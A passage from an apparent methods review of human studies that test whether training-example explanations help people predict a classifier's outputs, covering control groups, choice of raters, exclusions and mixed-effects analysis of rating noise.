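Among raters who gave an answer, those who saw random examples were correct slightly more often (43.3/76.7, or 56%) than those who saw prototype examples (50/92, or 54%). The 6.7-point gain from prototypes came entirely from fewer non-answers. Prototypes raised the share of raters who answered by about 15 points, with 6.7 points of correct answers and 8.6 points of wrong ones, which is about the split coin flips would produce.

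The prototype examples may still have been useful. Raters with random examples may have answered only when the sentence was easy, which would inflate their accuracy, and prototype examples may have given raters enough of a hunch to attempt the hard ones. But the data show a clear difference only in raters' willingness to answer, not in their ability to predict the model's output.

The 40% chance level makes both conditions look better than they were. It assumes that a rater who guesses picks "I have no idea" one time in five. A rater who has to choose a side has two right options out of four, so chance is 50%. If a share d of responses are non-answers and the rest are coin flips, the expected score is (1 − d)/2, which is 46% for the prototype condition and about 38% for the random condition. Both groups scored four or five points above their own chance level. A study can avoid this problem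 by making raters choose a side and asking separately how sure they are.

These percentages may also be based on few responses. Das and colleagues don't report the number of responses in each condition, but the percentages are consistent with 60 per condition. If so, participants made 30 correct predictions with prototype examples and 26 with random ones.

Das and colleagues also report accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs. Raters predicted 57% of the correct outputs and 43% of the incorrect ones. These figures average 50%, the score in the prototype condition. In the study's other task, people who saw no examples correctly judged whether a sentence contained propaganda 59% of the time. If raters in the prediction task had ignored the examples and the classifier and judged the sentences themselves with that accuracy, they would have matched 59% of the correct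 outputs and 41% of the incorrect ones, which is close to the actual results. The study had no group that predicted the classifier's output without examples, so it can't show that raters used the prototype examples at all.

### When random examples do harm

The other task did include such a group. Participants judged for themselves whether each sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time with no examples and 44% of the time with five random examples.

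Das and colleagues describe random selection as a way to get "a reasonable lower-bound" on performance. With the 20 balanced sentences, people who saw prototype examples did better than those who saw random examples but worse than those who saw none. Comparing only with random examples would therefore have made prototype examples look helpful, even though they left people worse at the task.

It's unclear why random examples lowered accuracy so much. People may have assumed the five sentences were related to the one they were judging and looked for a connection. Or the examples may have made more people give up. If 23.3% of responses were again "I have no idea", accuracy among those who answered would be about 57%, close to the score with no examples. Das and colleagues don't report non-answers for this task, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, random examples are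 a poor substitute for showing no examples, because a method can beat them merely by being less confusing.

This task measures whether people can spot propaganda, not whether they can predict the classifier's output. But confusing examples could distract raters from a prediction in the same way, so a study needs both a group that sees no examples and a group that sees random ones. Comparing results with these groups shows whether displaying examples helps at all and whether the method for choosing them matters.

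The same task has a second gap in its comparisons, because no group saw the classifier's output without the examples. Das and colleagues resampled the responses to imitate classifiers of different accuracy. Participants who saw both the output and the prototype examples were right 84% of the time if the classifier was always right and 26% if it was always wrong. People working alone were right 59% of the time, but as in the study of heat maps, the output by itself could account for most of the gain from 59% to 84%. When people saw only the prototype examples and the classifier was always wrong, they were right 38% of the time, so the examples alone can also steer people toward a wrong answer.

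### When random examples are as good as chosen ones

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) found that random examples can also help. They tried to teach people to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of their 1,600 reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and the other half from online workers who had only imagined a stay. A simple linear classifier distinguished real reviews from fake ones with 86.3% accuracy, partly because fake reviews mention "Chicago" a lot.

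The 480 participants were split evenly among six conditions. One group had no training. The others went through a tutorial before judging 20 new reviews on their own:

- a list of guidelines, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives
- ten random training reviews
- ten reviews chosen to cover as many of the classifier's important words as possible
- ten reviews chosen so that important words came up again after a gap, as in spaced repetition
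- the guidelines together with the spaced-repetition reviews

For each training review, participants guessed first, then saw the true label, the classifier's label and the ten most important words in colour.

Accuracy after the tutorials was around 60%, and every tutorial group did better than the group without training. The difference was statistically significant only for guidelines (p = .018) and random reviews (p = .007). All six groups had 80 people, so the smaller p-value means the larger gain, and random reviews produced the biggest improvement. Lai and colleagues had predicted that chosen reviews would beat random ones, but they found no significant difference.

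A study that compared only the chosen reviews with no training would probably have reported a small, uncertain benefit and credited it to the selection method. The random group's results suggest that most of any benefit came from practising on ten reviews and finding out the answers.

The result is limited as evidence about supporting examples. Participants judged the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. The selection methods were designed to find reviews that represented the classifier's behaviour in general, whereas a supporting example is chosen for one output. The random reviews also came with coloured words from the classifier. If those words carried most of the information, the choice of reviews could have added little. In interviews for an earlier, smaller version of the study, 7 of the 12 participants who had seen chosen reviews relied on memorised words or simple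 matching, including one who explained an answer with "Chicago is deceptive".

As tutorials, the random reviews helped participants' accuracy at least as much as the guidelines did, but participants were significantly less likely to call the random reviews useful.

Random selection did much worse in a pilot study in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016). Their method summarises a dataset with prototypes, chosen so that together they resemble the whole dataset, and "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. For a dog breed, a prototype might be a typical photograph, and a criticism might be a photograph of a dog in a costume.

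Participants saw a new photograph and had to assign it to one of six groups within a species, such as red fox or kit fox. Chance was therefore about 17%. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a journal club that reproduce the pilot's pages, includes the full results:

| What participants saw for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
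| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three conditions showed the same number of images, so the 20-point gap between prototypes and random images can't be due to quantity. Seeing all the images was no better than seeing a small random sample, and it took longer. Participants also couldn't work out the answer from the labels, because every condition showed images from all six groups.

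The pilot is far too small to support these comparisons, though. It had four participants, or three according to the slides presented by Kim and colleagues. Four people each answering 18 questions that counted, spread over four conditions, gives about 18 answers per condition, so a 20-point gap is three or four answers. The standard deviation in the prototype condition was 41 points. The correct answers were also the photographs' real categories, not a classifier's outputs, so the pilot measured how well images summarise a category.

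It also lacked a comparison for the criticisms. In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out that participants might have done as well with criticisms picked at random. The random condition doesn't test this because it replaced both the prototypes and the criticisms. Testing the criticisms would have required a group that saw the chosen prototypes plus a few random images. Likewise, the control in a study of supporting examples should be random only in the part that the study is testing.

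### Random examples with matching labels

In a classification task, supporting examples resemble the input more than random ones do, and they also have different labels. ProtoTEx shows how large the difference in labels can be. Only one of its 20 prototypes stands for sentences without propaganda, so at least four of the five examples on every screen represented prototypes for propaganda. In the training data, only 35.2% of sentences contain propaganda. Five random sentences would include fewer than two with propaganda on average, and on about three screens in four, most of the five would contain no propaganda. Raters in the two conditions therefore saw very different mixtures of labels, regardless of whether the examples were relevant.

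Drawing random examples from the predicted class removes most of this difference. In the running case, the classifier predicted "negative", so the control group would see five random negative reviews, perhaps about other faults in other genres. If raters do better with the supporting examples, something about those particular reviews must be helping, beyond the fact that they are negative.

This control also has a flaw in forward simulation. When all five reviews have the predicted label, a rater can score 100% by answering with that label, and supporting examples can't beat that. A better version has the same mix of labels as the supporting examples. In the running case, four of the five supporting reviews are labeled negative and one positive, so the control would show four random negative reviews and one random positive one. A rater who goes only by the labels then gives the same answer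 in both conditions, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the text.

Matching the labels leaves the same leak in both groups. If raters in both groups can score 90% by copying the labels, most may do so, and the study will then find no difference even if the supporting reviews are informative. The control works better in a balanced counterfactual test, where copying doesn't improve scores.

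### Examples found by word overlap

A method may beat random examples only because it finds training reviews on the same subject. A keyword search can do that without access to the classifier. A simple control picks, for each input, the five training reviews that share the most words with it, ignoring words such as "the" and "is".

This control could be hard to beat in the running case. All five supporting reviews share words with the input, mentioning a plot full of holes, cheap effects, or something that lasts "from start to finish", so a keyword search might well return the same list. If it did, people who found the reviews helpful would have learned nothing that required influence functions or the classifier's internal representation.

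Suppose raters score 66% with random examples that have matching labels, 72% with word-overlap examples and 72% with supporting examples. Relevant examples would then raise scores by six points, but a search engine could have supplied them. This result would support showing people relevant examples, but not selecting them with a method that takes hours of computing.

Access to the model should matter most when the model relies on something other than the subject of the text. For example, Pezeshkpour's group found that a classifier was relying on word overlap between two sentences, and only neighbours in the classifier's own representation revealed this. A plain search would look for training examples that share words with the input, not examples whose two sentences share words with each other. A study that includes only inputs on which the model behaves sensibly is therefore unlikely to detect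 an advantage of model-based methods.

There is no guarantee that they will. The examples with the highest influence can even lose to random ones on an automatic score.

### Label copying as the last test

Label copying comes last because the selection method already raises its accuracy. If copying matches the output on 90% of items and raters average 85%, the raters would have been more accurate had they copied the labels. Even if they were far more accurate than every control group, their accuracy would not be evidence that they learned anything from the text of the examples.

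How strict this comparison is depends on the items. On the 20 ProtoTEx sentences, the most common label on every screen was presumably "propaganda", so raters who copied it would have scored only 50%. Das and colleagues don't say whether raters could see the labels, but that hardly affects this study, because copying the most common one could not have produced a high score. In a study where the examples' labels usually match the output, showing the labels matters a great deal, and researchers should calculate the copying score before they recruit anyone.

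None of the studies here used every comparison, and few researchers could afford to. The three groups most worth paying for are one that sees no examples, one that sees random examples with matching labels, and one that sees the supporting examples. The scores for guessing, true labels and label copying can be calculated without participants. A fourth group, which sees examples found by word overlap, is necessary when researchers claim that their method works because it uses the model's internals.

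## Who should the raters be?

Comparison groups show whether supporting examples helped the people in the study, but the same examples may help other people more or less, depending on what they already know. Suppose a film critic, a machine-learning engineer and the person who built the classifier all read the running review and its five supporting reviews. The critic can tell that the reviewer enjoyed the film. The engineer suspects that a text classifier will react to phrases such as "full of holes". The builder has seen this classifier make the same mistake before.

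### Three kinds of expertise

Knowing the subject helps a rater see why an example resembles the input. A cardiologist can see similarities between two heart recordings that most people would miss. But subject experts may also assume the model will give the true label. A film critic, for instance, may predict "positive" simply because the review is positive. This habit already scores well on unbalanced items, so examples can add little. On balanced items, examples help only if they lead the critic to set their own opinion aside. "Lay" raters in film-review studies are subject experts too, because almost anyone can judge a film review.

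Raters' knowledge of machine learning can raise or lower the measured benefit of examples. The engineer knows to look for words the examples share, and may get more out of them than the critic does. But the engineer might also have guessed "negative" without any examples, which would leave less room for improvement. A group that scores 85% without examples can gain at most 15 points, while a group that scores 55% can gain up to 45.

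People learn how a particular model behaves by watching it. Developers have this knowledge before a study begins, and other raters can gain it during the study, as Chandrasekaran's raters did from feedback. Examples may not help developers predict mistakes they already know about, but they could still help explain why the model makes them.

Researchers can check for projection by asking raters, after the prediction test, for their own answers to the same items. On items that the model got wrong, a rater who projects will give the same answer both times. If supporting examples work, raters who saw them should repeat their answers on these items less often than raters who didn't. Raters' job titles and courses are a poorer guide than this check, because researchers use the word "expert" loosely. A later paper, for example, counts Hase and Bansal's undergraduates as an expert group.

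### Judging digits in an unfamiliar script

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested people with almost no subject knowledge. The study's neural network recognises handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. They recruited 98 native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. After an introduction to the digits, each participant judged 36 images, half of which the network had misclassified. The participant saw each image with three training images and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the network's output was correct, rather than predicting the output.

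Both groups saw training images of the digit that the network had predicted. One group saw nearest neighbours. The other saw images chosen by feature-guided neighbor selection, or FGNS. This method builds a typical image P of each digit from the median value of every pixel, and finds up to seven regions that matter most for recognising the digit. It then scores each training image N by how far it departs from the typical image in those regions:

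loss(N) = Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖², summed over the regions

Multiplying by Mᵢ keeps only the pixels in region i. The three images with the lowest loss become the explanation. The formula doesn't include the image being explained, so unless an earlier step narrows the candidates, every image the network classifies as a 4 gets the same three 4s as its explanation.

| | FGNS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
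| Average rating of correct outputs (1–5) | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Average rating of wrong outputs (1–5) | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Judgments that were right | 70% | 65% |
| Judgments that were wrong | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per image | 12.93 | 15.68 |

FGNS made people more suspicious of wrong outputs without making them doubt correct ones (interaction p = .003). The percentages of right and wrong judgments don't add up to 100%, presumably because some ratings fell on the neutral midpoint. Without those ratings, the FGNS group was right 80% of the time and the other group 76%, so, unlike in ProtoTEx, the gain doesn't come only from a greater willingness to answer. The estimate of the five-point difference in right judgments is imprecise. If the groups were of equal size, the reported standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. People did not find the FGNS examples significantly more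 helpful, and they did not trust the system more.

Three typical 4s show someone who can't read Kannada what a 4 looks like. The participants may have learned about the script and nothing about the network, in which case a Kannada reader would gain much less from the examples. Ford and Keane had no group of Kannada readers, and no group that saw random examples or no examples. A group that saw random images of the predicted digit would have been the most useful addition, because those images would also show what the digit usually looks like.

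### Experts and lay people on the same task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared experts with lay people directly. Participants predicted the response of one unit inside an image classifier, not the classifier's final output. Each unit was a feature map, a set of artificial neurons that all respond to the same visual pattern. In the main version, participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The images they learned from were either photographs or synthetic pictures generated by an algorithm to make the unit's activation very high or very low.

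In the first experiment, ten experts chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic pictures and close to half the time with neither. The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline for the synthetic pictures. The photographs came from held-out data, not the training set, but the result is still encouraging for explanations made of real examples.

The second experiment had 10 experts and 13 lay people. The experts were familiar with this type of network, and most also knew the technique behind the synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference between the groups (p = .44). Both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures. The researchers therefore suggest that future studies could use larger groups of lay people.

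That advice is reasonable for this task, but it may not apply to others. Everyone can recognise stripes and dogs' faces, so the experts knew more than the lay participants about machine learning but hardly more about the subject. Everyone also learned the right answer after each trial, which lay participants in particular said was helpful. The groups were also small. With nine synthetic pictures of each kind, participants averaged 72%, with two standard errors of 4 points. If experts and lay people varied equally, the gap between the groups in that condition would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The paper's test pooled several conditions, which narrows the margin but doesn't show that the groups were equal.

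The instructions may have mattered as much as the participants' backgrounds. The first author explained the task to each person and told lay participants that they were looking for the "favorite images" of a "computer program". If a study had asked them about feature-map activations instead, experts might have done much better for reasons unrelated to the examples.

### Who would use training examples?

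Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked who might want these explanations. Training data attribution methods, such as influence functions, trace a model's behaviour to its training data. The researchers interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. Six built models and four used them, and none had heard of training data attribution. The users had little interest in training data or no time to look into it. The builders spent much of their time on data, because bad data caused most of their bugs. The researchers concluded that model developers are the main audience and debugging is the main use.

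The next stage was a survey of 31 developers. They imagined debugging a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model with a tool that shows training examples relevant to an error, and chose how the tool should work. They could ask for one to ten examples. In 64% of the 61 choices they asked for ten, and nobody asked for one or two. They disagreed on whether the tool should look for examples to remove, relabel or give more weight. Their choice depended on what they suspected had caused the error.

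These are preferences, and ten was the maximum on offer, so the survey doesn't show whether people do better with ten examples than with five. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited largely through their own contacts and social media. Still, the developers they describe are very different from the usual rater, a crowdworker who does small paid tasks online. A developer reads the examples to check a hunch about one error, while a crowdworker sees a series of unconnected items and has no use for the answers.

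The developers also had different expertise. One who worked in telecommunications knew the model well but the subject poorly, and relied on colleagues from the business side to judge its output, saying "personally, I cannot know if the model is doing the correct thing". A crowdworker who reads film reviews knows the subject but has never seen the model. A prediction study with crowdworkers can show whether examples make sense to newcomers, but it gives little evidence about debugging.

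### Recruiting and screening raters

Researchers usually start recruiting with the filters a platform provides. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people on Mechanical Turk whether a person or a language model had written a text. They accepted only workers in the United States who had completed over 1,000 tasks and had more than 95% of their work approved. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who label text with a language model's help, used a similar approval filter on Prolific and also required English as a first language and some college education. These filters find people who are used to online tasks, but those people may not resemble the intended users.

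Researchers should set the pay to cover the time the task actually takes. Raters who earn a fixed sum for five long explanations have a reason to skip the reading, which hurts the condition with examples most because it has the most to read. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for judging five texts, and raised this to $1.75 or $2.25 when they added practice that required more reading. The Prolific study paid $12 an hour and increased the payment when the task took longer than expected.

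Raters should next take a comprehension check. In a prediction study, the check should mainly confirm that raters know they must give the model's output, not the true label. Researchers could show them a glowing review that the model classified as negative and ask which answer would score a point. All raters should take the same check before the researchers assign them to conditions.

Some projects also test raters' skill. In *ACORN* (2024), a collection of rated explanations, workers had to pass a test and then do trial rounds, after which the researchers picked 28 of them by hand. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a stricter method, in which 100 crowdworkers rated 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated. Only the 24 who agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time could continue. Selecting raters for agreement is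 sensible when the goal is consistent labels, but it is a bad way to find out whether examples help people. Raters who share the researchers' view of which answers are well supported will probably also share their view of which examples are relevant, and the study will then overstate how well the examples work for anyone else.

Practice with feedback helps raters only modestly. Clark and colleagues gave some raters three practice texts, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. Accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 55%. The improvement was significant overall but not for stories, news or recipes separately. Training with written instructions or with pairs of texts to compare did not help significantly. Raters in every condition of a prediction study need the same practice items.

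Attention checks come last, during the test. Borowski and colleagues inserted trials in which one of the two new photographs was a copy of an image already on the screen, to make the answer obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second. The researchers took this as a sign of good data and excluded nobody.

### How exclusions can create an effect

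The copied-photograph check needs images on the screen to copy, so the researchers could not use it in the condition without them. This would have mattered if more people had failed. Suppose a study of film reviews has 100 raters in each condition, and the examples don't help. In both conditions, 70 raters pay attention and score 60%, while 30 guess and score 50%, so the average is 57%. If an attention check removes all 30 guessers from only the condition with examples, that condition's average rises to 60%. The study would then report a three-point gain, which is larger than the one Hong and Roth found for written explanations.

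A minimum completion time can cause the same problem. People with five extra reviews to read take longer, so a rule that removes anyone who finishes in under four minutes will remove more people from the group without examples.

Rejecting participants on a judgment call is riskier still. Clark and colleagues rejected 445 participants, or 18.6%, after reading the reasons they gave for their answers. Some had copied text from the task, and others had written something "short, vague, or otherwise uninterpretable". An honest person who doesn't know how they reached their answer may write that way too. In a study of examples, someone who guessed after seeing examples can still write "it was like the third review", while someone who guessed without them has less to cite. A researcher who rejects vague reasons will therefore keep more of the guessers who saw examples than of those who didn't.

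Studies should explain even small exclusions. Ford and Keane report 98 participants, but the degrees of freedom in most of their tests imply 100. For response times, where they left out extreme values, the degrees of freedom imply 95. They don't explain the difference between 98 and 100, which is too small to change the result but shows how hard it can be to work out who was in an analysis.

The safest approach is to set the exclusion rules before collecting data, base them only on checks that raters take before learning their condition, and report the results with and without the excluded raters. Studies should at least report how many people in each group drop out after seeing their condition.

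### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater may also hand the task to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. People who worry about the problem were probably more likely to take part, and the survey doesn't measure how many answers came from language models.

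Velutharambath and colleagues cite two figures for how many workers use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30–40% of crowdworkers used them to produce text, and Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers who took the survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

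All these figures concern written answers. Raters in a prediction study mostly click on a label, so using a chatbot saves them less effort but also leaves less evidence. Researchers in the survey most often mentioned two signs of chatbot use, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and clicks can't show the first.

How much chatbot use distorts the results depends on what raters give the chatbot. Suppose a third of raters paste in each review, ask whether it is positive, and submit the answer. Examples make no difference to these raters, so a true gain of six points would be measured as four. If they also paste in the five training reviews, the study partly measures how well a chatbot uses examples.

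Of the researchers who took precautions, 68% used warnings, 61% used attention checks, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that autonomous agents can now complete a whole survey with no person involved, and they suggest laboratory or supervised online sessions when human answers are essential, as they are here. A laboratory costs more per rater, but for a study that needs only 50 or 100 people, it may be cheaper than working out afterward which of 500 raters were human.

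### Comparing the pools

| Raters | Cost | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Low, and recruitment is fast | Varied; few know machine learning and none know the model | High, if they do the work themselves |
| Students | Moderate; supervised sessions take staff time | Easy to specify by course | Moderate; they may know the researchers |
| Colleagues of the authors | Often nothing | High in machine learning, and sometimes they know the model | Low; they may know what result the authors want |
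| Professionals | High, and recruitment is slow | Closest to the intended users | High, unless they come from the authors' network |

Colleagues are tempting as raters because they will do a lot of work for free. For *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two unpaid volunteers from the authors' own institution each rated 528 responses. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give, two of the authors rated the answers for the main results. They did not know which model had written each answer, and they compared their ratings with those of two lay raters from Prolific on 191 items. Agreement was high, between 0.82 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

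This check works when raters apply written rules, because outsiders can learn the rules. It doesn't work when raters predict a model's output, because the authors have the advantage of knowing the model. Authors and close colleagues can help find confusing instructions in a pilot, but their predictions shouldn't count in the results.

Professionals are worth their cost when the task needs judgment that most people lack. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a group of crowdworkers rated the same 200 conversations. The experts agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did. How much the experts agreed on a question was only weakly correlated (0.17) with how close the crowdworkers came to the experts on it, so researchers could not have told from the experts' ratings where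 crowdworkers would be good enough.

For the film-review classifier, crowdworkers or students are reasonable raters for the main study, because they can read the reviews and researchers can recruit enough of them to fill several conditions. A second, smaller group of developers could predict the same items under the same conditions. Researchers would compare how much the examples improve each group's accuracy rather than the groups' overall accuracy, since developers may predict the classifier better with or without examples.

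## Where does rating noise come from, and what does it do to the result?

Even raters from a single, well-chosen pool will disagree about how the classifier labels a review. Some of this noise only makes the result less certain, but some shifts it and can make useful examples look weaker than they are or useless ones look helpful.

### Raters, items and the order of the test

Some people predict the classifier better than others, with or without examples. In studies that collect opinions, differences between people can account for most of the variation in scores. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) had 59 people score explanations on two datasets. Differences between participants accounted for 55% of the variance in scores on one dataset and 80% on the other, while differences between the examples they scored accounted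 for 7% and 1%. Some people tend to give high marks, but this doesn't make their predictions more accurate, so differences between raters should matter less in a prediction test.

Items also differ in how hard they are to predict. Almost everyone will predict "negative" for "Dull from start to finish", but people will disagree about the running review. After Hase and Bansal's raters saw explanations, only 7 of 13 answers for the "teary film" sentence were right, about what guessing would produce. A condition that happens to get more items like that one will look worse. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, guarded against this when they asked people to judge a language model's answers to eight exam problems. Everyone saw the same four problems, which made the conditions comparable. The other four were drawn at random from a larger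 set, so that the findings did not rest on a few hand-picked problems.

A rater can also be good at some items and bad at others, which statisticians call a rater-by-item interaction. A horror fan might read "sickening from start to finish" as praise and wrongly predict "positive", yet do well on comedies. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which compares ways of assigning rating work, describes a similar problem with a rater who has strict style preferences in one domain. Its remedy is to have the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, so the strictness affects all systems equally. Prediction studies can't fully copy this, because a rater who sees the same review under a second condition may remember it.

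Raters also learn as they go, and later they tire. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people how well they understood charts that explain a model, with and without accompanying text from a language model. Half of them saw the charts alone first. The text raised their ratings by 0.455 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.247 points for those who saw the text first. Truss and colleagues suggest that people who had first struggled with the charts alone gained more from the text. But the same pattern would appear if the text's true effect were 0.35 points and all ratings rose by about 0.10 between the two halves of the study. The rise would add to the effect for people who saw the text second and subtract from it for those who saw it first. Averaging the two orders cancels such a rise. A study in which everyone saw the text second would have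 reported 0.455, about 30% more than 0.35.

Testing people twice can also make useless examples look helpful, because a group that scores badly on the first test through bad luck will probably do better on the second. Hase and Bansal checked for this effect, called regression to the mean. The largest improvements they found were in conditions that started above the overall average or no more than 1.15 points below it, so bad luck on the first test is unlikely to explain them.

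Finally, some raters answer without reading. Arora and colleagues screened out people who predicted the output for a hotel review within five seconds, which they considered too little time to read it, but people who guess more slowly are harder to detect.

Prediction studies do avoid one source of noise that affects studies scored against the truth, which is an answer key with mistakes in it.

### How guessing shrinks a real gain

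Let λ be the share of answers that are guesses. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − λ) × attentive accuracy + λ × chance level.

Suppose examples raise the accuracy of attentive raters from 60% to 70%, and 20% of answers in each condition are random guesses, which are right 50% of the time. Observed accuracy is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58% without examples and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% with them. The study therefore measures a gain of 8 points instead of the true 10.

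If participants guess on a fraction λ of the questions, the measured gain is 1 − λ times what it would be without guessing. The number of answers needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so guessing multiplies that number by 1/(1 − λ)².

| Share of guesses | A true gain of 10 points appears as | Answers needed, relative to no guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1.00 |
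| 10% | 9 | 1.23 |
| 20% | 8 | 1.56 |
| 30% | 7 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.00 |

These factors are slightly too low, because guessing also pulls accuracy toward 50%, where individual answers vary most. In the worked example, the exact figure is about 1.62 rather than 1.56.

Guessing can shrink a measured gain when it is equally common in both conditions, but it can create or reverse one only when the rates differ. If the extra reading raises the share of guesses from 20% without examples to 30% with them, a true gain of 10 points (from 60% to 70%) appears as 6 points (from 58% to 64%). If attentive raters score 70% in both conditions, the same rise in guessing makes the examples seem harmful, because observed accuracy falls from 66% to 64%.

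Researchers can estimate λ from items with an obvious answer. With two options, a guesser gets half of them wrong, so λ is about twice the error rate. Participants in Borowski's second experiment missed 13 of 736 copied-photograph trials, which gives a λ of about 3.5%. Flawed items can make this estimate wrong. In Truss and colleagues' study, 32% of participants failed a question about whether 2010 came after 1990. With two options, that would mean 64% were guessing. But 27 of the 41 who failed it passed both of the other checks, and the explanations raised the ratings of those who failed at least as much as everyone else's. Truss and colleagues couldn't rule out a mistake in the answer key.

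### Separating the sources with a regression

If a study reports only the percentage of right answers, it ignores who gave each answer and to which item. Mixed-effects logistic regression takes both into account:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·x + uᵣ + vᵢ

Here p is the probability that rater r correctly predicts the output for item i, and x is 1 if the rater sees examples and 0 if not. The left side is the log-odds of a correct prediction. Using log-odds keeps p between 0 and 1.

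- β₀ sets the accuracy of an average rater on an average item without examples. A value of 0.41 means 60%.
- β₁ is the effect of the examples. A value of 0.44 raises 60% to 70%, but raises 90% only to 93%, since an easy item leaves less room to improve.
- uᵣ, the random intercept for the rater, absorbs how much better or worse than average this person is overall.
- vᵢ, the random intercept for the item, absorbs how much easier or harder than average this review is.

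The regression assumes that uᵣ and vᵢ follow normal distributions centred on zero, and it estimates how widely each varies. Treating items this way matters because researchers rarely care only about the particular reviews they used. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a meta-analysis of reasoning experiments, explains that researchers want to generalise to the whole population the items came from.

The equation has no term for learning or fatigue. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of how to order explanations of recommendations, adds a term for each trial's position in the test. This works only if the order of conditions varies between raters, since otherwise position and condition change together. The equation also doesn't correct for guessing, so β₁ will still be too small if some raters answer without reading. Rater-by-item differences remain in the unexplained variation, because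 if a rater answers an item only once, we can't tell whether a mistake came from that rater's particular difficulty with the item or from chance.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) uses a regression of the same form to test whether people can tell a language model's poems from human ones. The estimated probability that a participant called a poem human was 54% for human poems and 52% for the model's. The random intercepts for participants and poems had almost no variance, so there was little difference between participants in how readily they answered "human", or between poems in how human they seemed. The intercepts mattered far more in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for medical images, where adding intercepts for participants and images to the baseline model greatly improved the fit (χ² = 227.86 for two extra parameters).

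Researchers choose which groups get an intercept. Arora and colleagues divided participants into five cohorts, each with different test reviews, and gave each cohort its own intercept. These intercepts account for some cohorts happening to get harder reviews, but not for differences in skill between people in the same cohort.

### When the effect itself varies

The equation assumes that examples help every rater, on every item, by the same amount in log-odds. Random slopes drop that assumption:

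log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + (β₁ + sᵣ + tᵢ)·x + uᵣ + vᵢ

The term sᵣ is how much more or less than average the examples help rater r, and tᵢ is the corresponding difference for item i. If a few raters gain a lot and the rest gain nothing, a different sample of raters could give a very different average. A regression without these slopes leaves out this variation, so its interval is too narrow.

When Truss and colleagues added a slope for each participant, the estimated effect on perceived understanding stayed at 0.352, but its standard error grew from 0.041 to 0.066. The effect's standard deviation across participants was 0.49, larger than the average effect, and about a quarter of participants gave lower ratings with the text than without it. The effect remained statistically significant, but in a study with a weaker effect, a standard error 60% larger would turn p = .003 into p = .06.

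Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue for including every slope the design supports. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that slopes the data don't need make real effects harder to detect. Dropping slopes after seeing the results is risky in a prediction study, because the claim is usually that examples help people in general, on reviews in general, and slopes for raters and items test that claim directly. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulates human rating studies to see how often they detect real differences. Its simulations include slopes for both raters and items but assume that slopes and intercepts are uncorrelated, partly so that the calculation works reliably.

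The design limits which slopes researchers can estimate. In a between-rater study, each person sees only one condition, so researchers can't estimate how much the examples changed that person's accuracy. The items appear in both conditions, so researchers can still include a slope for each item. In a mixed design, everyone first takes a test without examples and then takes a second test in one of several groups. The effect is then an interaction, the difference between groups in how much they improve from the first test to the second. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) gives a rule under which each rater needs a slope for first versus second test. Under the same rule, each item needs a slope for the full interaction if every group answers the same items both times.

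### Agreement is not accuracy

Studies often report how much raters agree as a sign of data quality. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

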